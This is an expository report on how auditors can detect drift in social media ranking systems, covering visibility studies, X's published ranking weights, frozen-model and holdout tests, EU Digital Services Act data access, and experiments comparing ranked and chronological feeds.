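Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) later used much denser data in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. They tracked 67 political accounts from 3 to 28 April 2026 and recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos. They divided these counts by each account's follower count and compared opposing sides on ICE, Trump, and Israel and Palestine.

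When the researchers treated each hourly reading as a separate observation, the difference in reach between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian accounts was highly statistically significant (p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷). It was no longer significant once they reduced the data to one value per account (p = 0.81). Hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical, so the 173,050 relevant readings contained about as much information as 960 independent videos. Those videos came from only a few dozen accounts, and the researchers had assigned sides by account.

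To confirm that the method was at fault, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly assigned accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that there was no real difference between the sides. The test on hourly readings gave a false positive 95% of the time, while the test on accounts did so about 4% of the time, as expected.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their opinions. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israel account, which lowers views per follower because views grow more slowly than follower counts. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The study also began tracking pro-Palestinian videos within an hour of posting, compared with a median of 128 hours for pro-Israel videos.

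TikTok could still have suppressed some content, because the study covered 25 accounts on Israel and Palestine and 31 on Trump, and samples that small could rule out only large differences. The study might well have missed a real disadvantage that made one side's accounts lose about 70% of head-to-head comparisons with the other side's. It also began more than two months after the takeover, so it cannot show whether anything changed.

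*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for a before-and-after test. It reports 323 experiments with sock puppet accounts. A preprint of the work, *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia that ran over 27 weeks. Anyone who repeated the procedure under TikTok's new owners would also have to measure the supply of political videos, because 2024 was an election year.

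*Instagram Shadowbans* (Shao, 2025) tried to separate users' interest from ranking by training a neural network on older posts to predict likes. If a group's likes rose overall but fell short of the prediction, Shao treated this as a sign that Instagram was limiting the group's reach. By this test, Instagram had limited the reach of pro-Palestinian accounts, but not Zionist accounts, from as early as a week after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Like any study that compares groups of accounts, this one risks counting too many observations.

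The idea is useful when an auditor has only public data, but the conclusion is fragile. The network based its predictions partly on an account's recent likes, so it could overestimate likes as a surge of interest faded. The statistical tests also compared individual posts, but the 11,428 pro-Palestinian posts came from 25 accounts, so a few accounts losing popularity could have produced the result.

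### When the comparison group changes

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems, but if the ranking system changes during the experiment, it is unclear which version the researchers tested.

The control group's feed changed partway through the 2020 Facebook experiment that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta from 24 September to 23 December. In the experiment, a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by about 70% compared with the ranked feed that the control group used. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the November election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues had not reported that the control group's feed changed.

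To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of links to more than a thousand news sources. After the election, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% and stayed lower until early March 2021. They concluded that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied from election day to the end of the experiment, they lowered the ranked feed's average over the full three months by about 13%. Without them, the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. If the changes were in force throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been 22%.

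The inputs to that calculation are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues rated news sources, while Guess and colleagues classed a post as untrustworthy if the user who posted it had two or more reports against them. The supply of false stories also changed after the election, and Bagchi and colleagues think a surge may have affected their estimate. Their figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, which is generally weaker evidence than a randomised experiment like the one Guess and colleagues ran.

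The experiment is still sound evidence of how a chronological feed compared with the ranking Facebook used that autumn, but much weaker evidence about Facebook's ranking in general. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have known that the system had changed during the study.

The argument has since widened to all the 2020 studies that academics conducted with Meta. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data, but reject the charge that the academics let Meta control the coding of their variables. That charge is separate from Bagchi and colleagues' point, which holds even if the academics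 were fully independent.

Later changes at Meta have made the findings even harder to apply. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) discusses a newer paper from the same project. The researchers acknowledge that the intervention they tested is no longer possible in the United States, where Meta ended third-party fact-checking in April 2025.

With a dated log of ranking changes, Guess and colleagues could have analysed the weeks before and after the emergency changes separately. Researchers routinely register their plans before an experiment, but Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms do not register significant changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

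## What code releases, frozen models and holdouts add

An auditor outside a platform has to infer when a ranking system changed and what the change did. People with access to the company's systems can find out more directly by comparing versions of the code, running a saved copy of the old ranking model alongside the new one, or withholding the changes from a random group of users. Comparing code requires the least cooperation from the company but gives the weakest evidence.

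### X's code releases

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so it offers the best test of what an auditor can learn from such a release. Robison (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Elon Musk released portions of the algorithm on 31 March 2023. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, a like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as much as 75. The release did not include the trained model or its data.

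Platforms change such weights often, so a published list is useful only while the company keeps it current, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out. Twitter updated its list once soon after the release. But according to Hutchinson's *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026), Musk did not keep his promise of regular updates.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised that within seven days X would publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and that it would repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. The code appeared on 20 January, but PPC Land (2026) found no advertising code, trained model or training data in it. The code listed 15 actions that the system predicts, but not the weight given to each. X withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't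 a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The January release gave auditors less information about the weights than the 2023 release did.

| Release | Engagement weights | Trained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | No | Small demonstration model | None reported |
| August 2026 | Yes | Training code, but no production model reported | Synthetic data |
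| September to early December 2026 | Yes, with changes | No production model reported | None reported |

X did not keep to the four-week schedule. The notes that X (2026) published on 15 May, 16 weeks after the January release, list no update in between. The next known release came 13 weeks later, on 13 August. X appears to have published updates at least monthly since late September.

The May release lets outsiders run the system from retrieval to ranking, but its model has only two layers. The August release was more useful. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists the weights X was using. A reply now counted for five reposts rather than 27, but X had also replaced the model that predicts replies, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

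The August weights multiply predicted probabilities. A user report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, but the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like, so the report term is on average less than half the size of the like term (234 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.47). Some readers concluded from the weights alone that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a correction the next day.

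Regular code releases let an auditor track the weights over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Mick gives figures for early December. Mick reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, so an auditor should check these figures against the code.

| Predicted action | August weight | December weight | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
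| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, because doubling every weight would leave the order unchanged. X raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29% and the weight on likes by 42%. The penalty therefore fell relative to likes, although the 29% increase on its own looks like a decision to listen more to complaints. The bigger change is that likes now count for more relative to everything else in the table.

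Even a current list of weights may not describe the feed a given user sees. According to Antipov, some of the published settings depend on which experiment a user is in. X has also written code that stops counting predicted replies for posts that fish for them, but Mick found that the final switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is active.

Safety labels can also limit a post's reach. Some keep a post out of strangers' feeds but leave it visible to the author's followers. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported that X is testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. The tool may help someone who suspects a hidden restriction, but it doesn't show what the ranking system favours.

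In July 2026, Musk promised to publish the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matches the software X runs. No public report shows that this check has taken place.

### Why comparing code can miss drift

The published weights multiply predictions from a neural network. The code defines the network's structure, but the predictions also depend on the network's parameters, the numbers it learns from records of what users did.

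Comparing code releases can reveal a new weight or a new network design. But if X retrains the network after a month in which quarrels drew most of the replies, the parameters will change and quarrels may rise in the feed, even though the code is the same.

X has made this problem worse by moving more of its ranking into the trained model. X says in its notes that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning every input its staff designed to indicate relevance. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that political preferences are now in the model rather than in code that people can read. He expects the model to favour right-wing populists because their posts draw strong reactions, but offers no measurement of this.

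Changes to the network can also be deliberate. Musk said in October 2026 that X was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Such a model could promote long posts without any change to the published weights.

Publishing the parameters would help because auditors could then run the model and see what it selects. They would have to run it, because a large network can have billions of parameters, and no one can tell by reading them whether they favour hostile posts.

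### Running the old model next to the new one

A frozen model is a saved copy of an earlier ranking model, which an auditor runs on current content to show how the live model differs. A test for drift between January and December would have five steps:

1. In January, the company saves the whole ranking system, including the parameters, the weights, the retrieval stage and the code that prepares the inputs. The auditor keeps a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered them.
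2. In December, the auditor draws a random sample of requests for a feed. For each request, the company records the user's history and the posts available at that moment.
3. Both systems rank the same posts for the same users. Users don't see the results.
4. The auditor uses one classifier to score the top 20 posts from each system, without knowing which system chose them.
5. The auditor subtracts the January system's average score from the December system's.

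The result is S(R_Dec, C, U) − S(R_Jan, C, U), the definition of value drift. Outsiders can only approximate it.

The test is also precise, because each request serves as its own control. If the hostile share of the top 20 correlates at 0.8 between the two systems, the auditor needs a tenth as many requests as two separate samples would need in total.

An auditor can also combine old and new parts to find out where a change came from. Here is an invented example:

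| Predictions | Weights | Hostile share of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| January | January | 15.0% |
| January | December | 15.4% |
| December | January | 17.2% |
| December | December | 17.9% |

The new weights alone add 0.4 percentage points, while the retrained model alone adds 2.2. An auditor who compared just the code would have found only the smaller cause. The same approach works for retrieval, but it can't detect drift there if both systems rank posts that the December retrieval stage has already chosen.

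The January model may need an input that the company no longer collects, such as a count of profile visits. Filling the gap with zeros would change the old model's choices and could look like drift. The company can keep calculating old inputs for the sampled requests, which takes little computing. If it plans to drop an input, the auditor should first run the old model with and without it. If removing the input moves the hostile share by half a percentage point, later results will be uncertain by at least that much.

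The company could also save a copy of the model every month and compare consecutive versions while their inputs still overlap. Adding up the monthly differences gives an estimate for the year, but it also adds up the errors. A small bias that recurs every month would be twelve times as large by the end.

New content also makes it harder to compare the old model with the current one. X's system stores learned numbers in a fixed table, and a hashing formula assigns each account or post to positions in that table. A new account can land on positions whose numbers the January model learned from other accounts, so the old model's scores for it are partly arbitrary. Some of the difference between the systems would then reflect the old model's age rather than a change in values.

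To check whether the old model's age explains the estimated drift, the auditor can repeat the test using only posts from accounts that existed in January. The auditor can also have both systems rank a stored set of January posts, although the newer model may have been trained on people's reactions to them. If the estimated drift is similar each time, the old model's age is a less likely explanation.

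The company can also retrain the January design on December's data. If the retrained version favours hostile posts as much as the live system does, the cause is probably the data rather than the engineers' design changes. This still counts as value drift, since the definition doesn't require intent. To measure noise, the company can train two copies of one model from different random starting points and compare their choices.

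A frozen-model test can't show how people would have reacted to the feeds that the old system chose, because nobody saw them.

### Twitter's political amplification study

A holdout keeps some users on the older version, so it shows how people react to that version. Companies run holdouts mainly to measure activity and retention, but they can also record what each group sees.

The best-known example is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, by Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), a team that included Twitter staff. When Twitter introduced its ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. By 2020, this group had nearly two million daily active accounts. The researchers counted how many people in each group saw tweets by legislators from seven countries between April and August 2020:

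amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

A figure of 0% means that tweets reached the same share of both groups. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The study did not find that Twitter amplified the far left and far right more than moderate parties.

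This measure counts people reached rather than shares of a feed, so every party can score above zero at once. That could happen if ranked feeds contain more politics, for example. The gaps between parties are therefore more informative than any one party's score.

The study is strong evidence of a partisan difference because Twitter assigned users at random and the researchers could count what people saw. It did not establish why the difference arose, and it did not measure drift, since it compared two kinds of feed over a few months. Twitter could have used the same holdout to look for drift by repeating the calculation every quarter and checking whether the gaps between parties grew.

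A holdout built to measure drift would keep some users on the January ranking system, rather than a chronological feed, and withhold every later ranking change from them. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms usually reserve long holdouts for their most important changes because of the engineering work involved. Such holdouts leave out the many small launches whose effects may add up.

### What goes wrong in long holdouts

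Twitter's engineers could keep changing the ranked feed during the four years before the study, so the study's results describe the ranking of mid-2020 rather than one treatment that began in 2016. People in the two groups also had those four years to follow different accounts. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, since a long experiment often measures a sequence of changes whose individual effects are hard to isolate. Starting a new holdout every quarter would help, because the auditor could compare groups that left the main system at different dates.

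Shared training data can also make the groups too similar, as it may have done in the sleep-reminder experiment. If the holdout's model keeps retraining on data from all users, 99% of its data may come from people using the live system.

Training the holdout's model only on its own users' data avoids this but leaves the model with far less data, which could make its feed worse regardless of the ranking design. A fairer comparison would add a group of the same size that uses the new ranking design, with a model trained only on that group's data, so that both models have similarly limited data. But neither would behave quite like the live system, which learns from all users.

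A holdout of individual users cannot isolate them from changes in what creators post. Suppose hostile posts made up 10% of the supply before a ranking change, and creators responded by raising that share to 14%. The holdout, which has a chronological feed, sees 14%, while users with the ranked feed see 21%. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 7 points, but without the ranking change both would have seen about 10%, so the full effect is 11 points. Huszár and colleagues acknowledged the related limitation that people with the chronological feed still saw posts shared by people with the ranked one.

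A company could capture such effects by assigning whole countries or communities to each version, so that creators and their audiences are mostly on the same one. But even a global platform has few countries to compare, and posts cross borders. An experiment on creators, like the one Lada and colleagues ran at Facebook, can measure part of the response without dividing up the whole service.

Holdouts also lose people over time. If 30% of the remaining members leave each year, about 24% of the original group will be left after four years. If one version drives away more people than the other, or different kinds of people, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, even though assignment was random. The holdout will also lack newcomers unless the company keeps assigning some to it. An auditor should insist that the company enrol new users regularly and keep a record of everyone who was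 ever in each group.

### Passing an audit and behaving differently elsewhere

A platform could recognise sock puppet accounts, which tend to be new and to behave too regularly, and give them a milder feed. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it ran. TikTok banned 20 of the accounts that Mosnar and colleagues used, so platforms can evidently recognise some sock puppets.

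Giving auditors access to the company's systems creates other ways to mislead them. The company could submit a model that it doesn't use, or switch off a controversial feature during the weeks of the audit. It could also apply a different rule to a small group of users and leave that group out of the data. A visit by outside reviewers, like the one Musk promised, would show only what X was running at the time.

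A company that knows which values an auditor measures can improve those and neglect the rest, so auditors have reason to keep their measures secret. They also need to fix the measures in advance, so that they can't choose convenient ones later. They can do both by giving a third party a sealed list before collecting the data and opening it afterward.

Random sampling of production logs makes most of these tactics harder. For every feed, the company records the user's history, the available posts, the scores, the model version and the final order. At the end of each day, it sends the auditor a hash of the complete log, and the auditor then chooses which entries to inspect. The company doesn't know which feeds the auditor will pick when it serves them, so it can't behave well only for the sampled feeds. It also can't edit an entry afterwards, because the log would no longer match the hash.

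Suppose a company uses an undisclosed rule for 1% of feeds. A random sample of 500 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If the rule affected only one feed in a thousand, the probability would fall to 39%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 feeds to reach 95%. For rules that target a few accounts or last a few hours, the auditor needs larger samples of those accounts or periods.

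An auditor also has to recognise any unusual feed in the sample. The most direct way is to run the saved model on the logged inputs and check that it reproduces the logged scores. X's design would make this easier, because its network scores each post independently of the other candidates. A later step rearranges posts to keep similar ones apart, so the auditor would have to rerun that step too.

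The logs could still be false if the software recorded one feed and showed another. To test this, an auditor can recruit volunteers who record their screens and later permit the auditor to compare the recordings with the company's logs. The company must not know who the volunteers are until it has sent the hash.

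## What the law lets auditors see

An auditor can run a frozen model or inspect a production log only if the company cooperates or a law compels it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders a right to some internal data, but it doesn't require companies to save old ranking models or run long holdouts. Its strictest rules cover services that at least 10% of the EU's population visit each month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Peers's legal overview, *Digital Services Act* (2026), notes that the Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the services covered by these rules in August 2026.

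| Provision | What it produces | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Article 34 | The company's own assessment of its risks | Yearly, and before some major changes |
| Article 37 | An outside auditor's report on whether the company complied | Yearly |
| Article 40(4) | Internal data for approved researchers | For the period a regulator sets |
| Article 40(12) | Public posts for eligible researchers | Continuously, in principle |

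The assessments and audits are snapshots. Only data access could give an auditor repeated measurements.

### Yearly assessments and audits

Article 34 requires a company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, including those from its ranking system. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors or people's mental well-being. The duty would probably cover a feed's drift towards extreme dieting but not a drift from sport to cooking.

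The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) also requires the company to assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Replacing a chronological feed with a ranked one would presumably qualify, but raising the weight on comments from 2 to 2.5 or routine retraining probably wouldn't. Drift that builds up through hundreds of small launches could therefore go unassessed until the next yearly report.

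Even the yearly report may not measure what the feed contains. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how TikTok's 2025 assessment dealt with repeated exposure to similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok rated a whole category of "online engagement risks" together, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. It said little about how often similar videos follow a first viewing, and didn't say how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules, but its main safeguard spaces out similar videos that don't break them. If next year's rating is also medium, an auditor won't know whether the feed has changed.

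Published audits have not filled this gap. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that companies in the first round of audits interpreted the law's definitions in widely different ways. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) says that auditors have mostly checked only procedures. It adds that X received the only critical report of the first cycle and then changed auditors. Whatever X's reason, an auditor that wants to be rehired has an incentive to be lenient.

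The 2026 reports are out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes Tech Policy Press's searchable library of published reports. An auditor could use the library to notice, for example, that a company has stopped mentioning a safeguard. That would be a reason to test the feed, but not evidence that the feed had changed.

### Requests for internal data

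Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a platform's algorithms work. It also lets vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project, request internal data to study systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests.

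Records of what users saw would be especially valuable. If a company had kept three years of them, a researcher could score a random sample from each month with the same classifier and build the whole series at once, even if nobody outside the company had collected feeds at the time.

However, a company can object that the requested data do not exist, so a researcher can't use this procedure to obtain the results of a holdout the company never ran or a January model it has deleted. The regulation's examples mention change logs for content moderation but not for ranking. Companies must provide change logs that researchers need to understand the data, though, so a researcher could argue that a record of ranking changes is necessary to interpret old feeds. Access ends on a date the regulator sets, so long-term monitoring may require new applications.

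The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send a request to the company. If the company objects and rejects the regulator's answer, mediation can take up to 65 more. The two periods can total 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the time spent on the objection itself. This delay matters more for an audit of the current feed than for one of old records.

One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator, which handles requests to TikTok, replied on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed on five of seven counts. Among other things, the regulator said the team had not given enough detail about its independence from commercial interests or sufficiently proved that it could keep the data secure. A better-prepared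 team might succeed, since these are faults in the application rather than a refusal to release ranking data.

Few others have tried. Before the portal opened, 103 researchers told the Irish regulator in a survey that they expected to submit 602 requests within a year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, the European Commission reports. In mid-2026, another law firm, Matheson, was still waiting for the Irish regulator to send its first request for internal data to a company. The right to these data could help auditors detect drift, but its practical value was still unproven.

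### Public data and the case against X

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more forcefully. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers access. Bekavac and Palmieri list four failures: X interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and for how long, and banned them by contract from collecting data independently.

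In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct this. X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data from the site. X has six months to comply, and an independent audit will follow. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, partly because of its audit measures.

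Better access won't be enough if the data are as incomplete as those from Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces. Bekavac and Palmieri trace most of the missing Instagram posts to Meta's minimum follower count. Between 18% and 23% of TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. An auditor who searches in December for posts from January will therefore find a smaller and less political supply than users had at the time. This would make January's amplification ratio for politics too high, which could hide a real rise later in the year. Auditors can avoid this by collecting posts at the same delay after publication in every wave.

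The research interfaces also leave out labels showing that a platform has reduced a post's reach. Bekavac and Palmieri recommend that X's auditor compare the data researchers receive with what users see, rather than just check that an application form exists.

The Commission also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Meta has since settled other findings from that month, about reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. The European Commission's announcement of that settlement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, doesn't mention researcher access.

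### Action against engagement-driven feeds

Three preliminary findings in 2026 concern the design of feeds. In February, the European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Companies usually count frequent visits as a success, so the Commission was treating a retention measure as a possible sign of harm.

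In July, the European Commission told Meta to make its recommendations less engagement-oriented and to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says that Meta disregarded available information about minors' use at night.

The finding of 6 November dealt more directly with ranking. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its For You feed would draw people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit preferences and stop relying on viewing time. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision.

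European Commission investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to an official, they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The case suggests that a regulator can challenge what a ranking system does without reading its code. It doesn't show drift, because the Commission only had to find that the feed posed a risk, not that it had changed. The Commission could measure change by repeating the same tests every few months, but other researchers can't repeat them because it keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

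Martin also describes the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. The word "solely" would let a company comply by adding one survey term with a tiny weight, so an auditor would need to see the weights or the resulting feeds to judge whether the law had changed anything.

### What the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes

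The Knight-Georgetown Institute has proposed rules that would produce regular measurements. Platforms would publish their ranking weights, their sources of input data, and the metrics they use to measure long-term user value and to judge product teams. They would also continuously run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results, and have an independent third party audit them.

They would also continuously publish a representative sample of the public posts that people see in a typical session. This may be the most useful proposal for detecting drift. Anyone could score the sample every week with the same classifier, and it would reflect drift from retraining, which published weights don't show. The auditor would still need to know the supply of posts and the mix of users.

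The institute argues that regulators could do much of this under the DSA. For example, they could interpret "main parameters" to include the actual weights, and auditors could inspect the design and results of holdouts. It expects publication to improve companies' behaviour, because the results would show when product changes had left users less satisfied than the holdout group. That depends on companies publishing measures of satisfaction, not just retention.

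One objection is cost. The institute itself acknowledges that a large holdout can slow a small platform's growth and that a service can run only so many at once. But a holdout that measures a year of combined changes can be fairly small. Suppose a quality measure's standard deviation across users equals its average, as in the earlier example of 500 launches. For an 80% chance of detecting a 1% change against the much larger group of other users, the holdout needs about:

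(2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 78,400 users

That is less than 0.2% of the users on a platform with 45 million, roughly the size at which the DSA's strictest rules begin to apply. Detecting a 9.5% fall would require only about 900 users. The company would still have to pay engineers to keep the old version working.

Holdouts can also deprive people of improvements. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which found that TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide. This is a serious reason to give safety changes to everyone and to exclude minors from holdouts, though it doesn't establish that the missing changes caused his death. The company would then have to measure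 the effects of those safety changes without the holdout.

Companies may also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Under the Commission's data-access regulation, commercial considerations are not automatic grounds for refusing vetted researchers, but they can justify stricter conditions, such as analysis inside a secure system. This addresses the objection well for confidential audits, but it doesn't settle whether companies should have to publish their weights. X has published its weights, so publication is feasible, though other companies may have more to lose.

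Privacy is a weaker objection to the institute's proposals than to other kinds of access, because holdout results would be anonymous totals and the weights would describe the whole system, not individual users. Records of what each person saw are much more sensitive. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X considered some data too sensitive for researchers yet sold it for $5,000 a month, but their argument covers only public posts.

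Published weights could help spammers decide which actions to fake. Platforms could publish the weights after a delay, which would still let auditors track changes. Platforms might also improve only the measures they have to publish, but an auditor could apply a sealed list of other measures to the published sample of posts.

### Disclosure and choice in the United States and Australia

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, comes close to part of the institute's proposal. It requires platforms to explain aspects of their ranking and describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users. The descriptions must include the experiments' effects on how much people view or engage with content that users consider high or low quality.

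A full set of such results could reveal drift that no single test can detect. In the earlier example of 500 launches, adding up the measured effects would give a total fall of about 10%, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points if each test had a million users per group. An auditor could detect that decline if the company reported every launch and the effects were additive. The estimate might still be too favourable, because companies tend to launch changes that did well in tests by chance. The total would also leave out any effects of retraining between experiments.

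Most other rules on feeds give people a choice rather than information. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, which uses personal data about the user. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) add that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards the profiled one.

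Australia's "My Feed, My Way" plan, announced in September 2026, would let people over 16 choose between personalised recommendations and posts from accounts they follow. Jungco (2026) reports in *Australia Makes Social Media Algorithms Optional* that platforms would have to tell users about the choice or face penalties of up to AU$109.2 million. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) instead describes personalised feeds as opt-in under the plan, a difference that matters because many people never change a default.

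Someone who switches to a follow-only feed avoids later changes to the ranked one. The option doesn't reveal what those changes were, but it gives auditors a second feed for comparison. Comparing the people who use each feed would be less informative, because those who turn off recommendations may already differ in how often they visit and how satisfied they are. Hutchinson reports that Meta and other companies say engagement always declines with chronological feeds. A decline in engagement wouldn't show whether people are worse off, and auditors couldn't find out under the Australian plan unless the government also required platforms to assign some users to each feed at random.

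## What long experiments show about ranking and retention

Platforms have repeatedly given random groups of users a chronological feed, and those users have spent less time on the service than people with the ranked feed. This is good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement increases use. But a ranking change that increases use in a two-week test may not improve retention. In several well-known experiments, a change that looked good at first turned out badly, or the reverse. There is even less public evidence about what happens to retention when a ranking system drifts over hundreds of changes.

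### Ranked feeds against chronological feeds

A 2014 internal Facebook report found that when people could turn ranking off, they spent less time in their feeds, posted less and logged in less often, according to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users*, which summarises a *Washington Post* article.

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on the leaked results, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main ones. Engagement fell, people hid 50% more posts, and posts from groups rose to the top. Yet Facebook made more money from these users, so a company that judged the test by short-run revenue would have preferred the feed that people engaged with less.

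Cunningham and colleagues give figures for what appears to be the same test and for three later comparisons.

| Experiment | Effect of a mostly chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent was down 3% after 10 days and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent was down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent was down 10% on average over three months |
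| Twitter's holdout, begun in 2016 | Users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day |

The 2020 results come from the experiments that Guess and colleagues ran with Meta. The Twitter figure comes from an early version of *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023). Bandy and Lazovich found that the share of borderline abusive tweets was about 8% higher in the chronological timeline than in the ranked one, but that people with the ranked timeline saw more of them in total. Since people with the chronological timeline saw 38% fewer tweets, they would have seen about a third fewer borderline abusive tweets (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67). When two feeds differ this much in use, an auditor should report totals as well as shares.

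All the figures in the table measure use rather than retention. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that their chronological groups also had substantially lower retention, and that the gap lasted for months or years, but they published no numbers.

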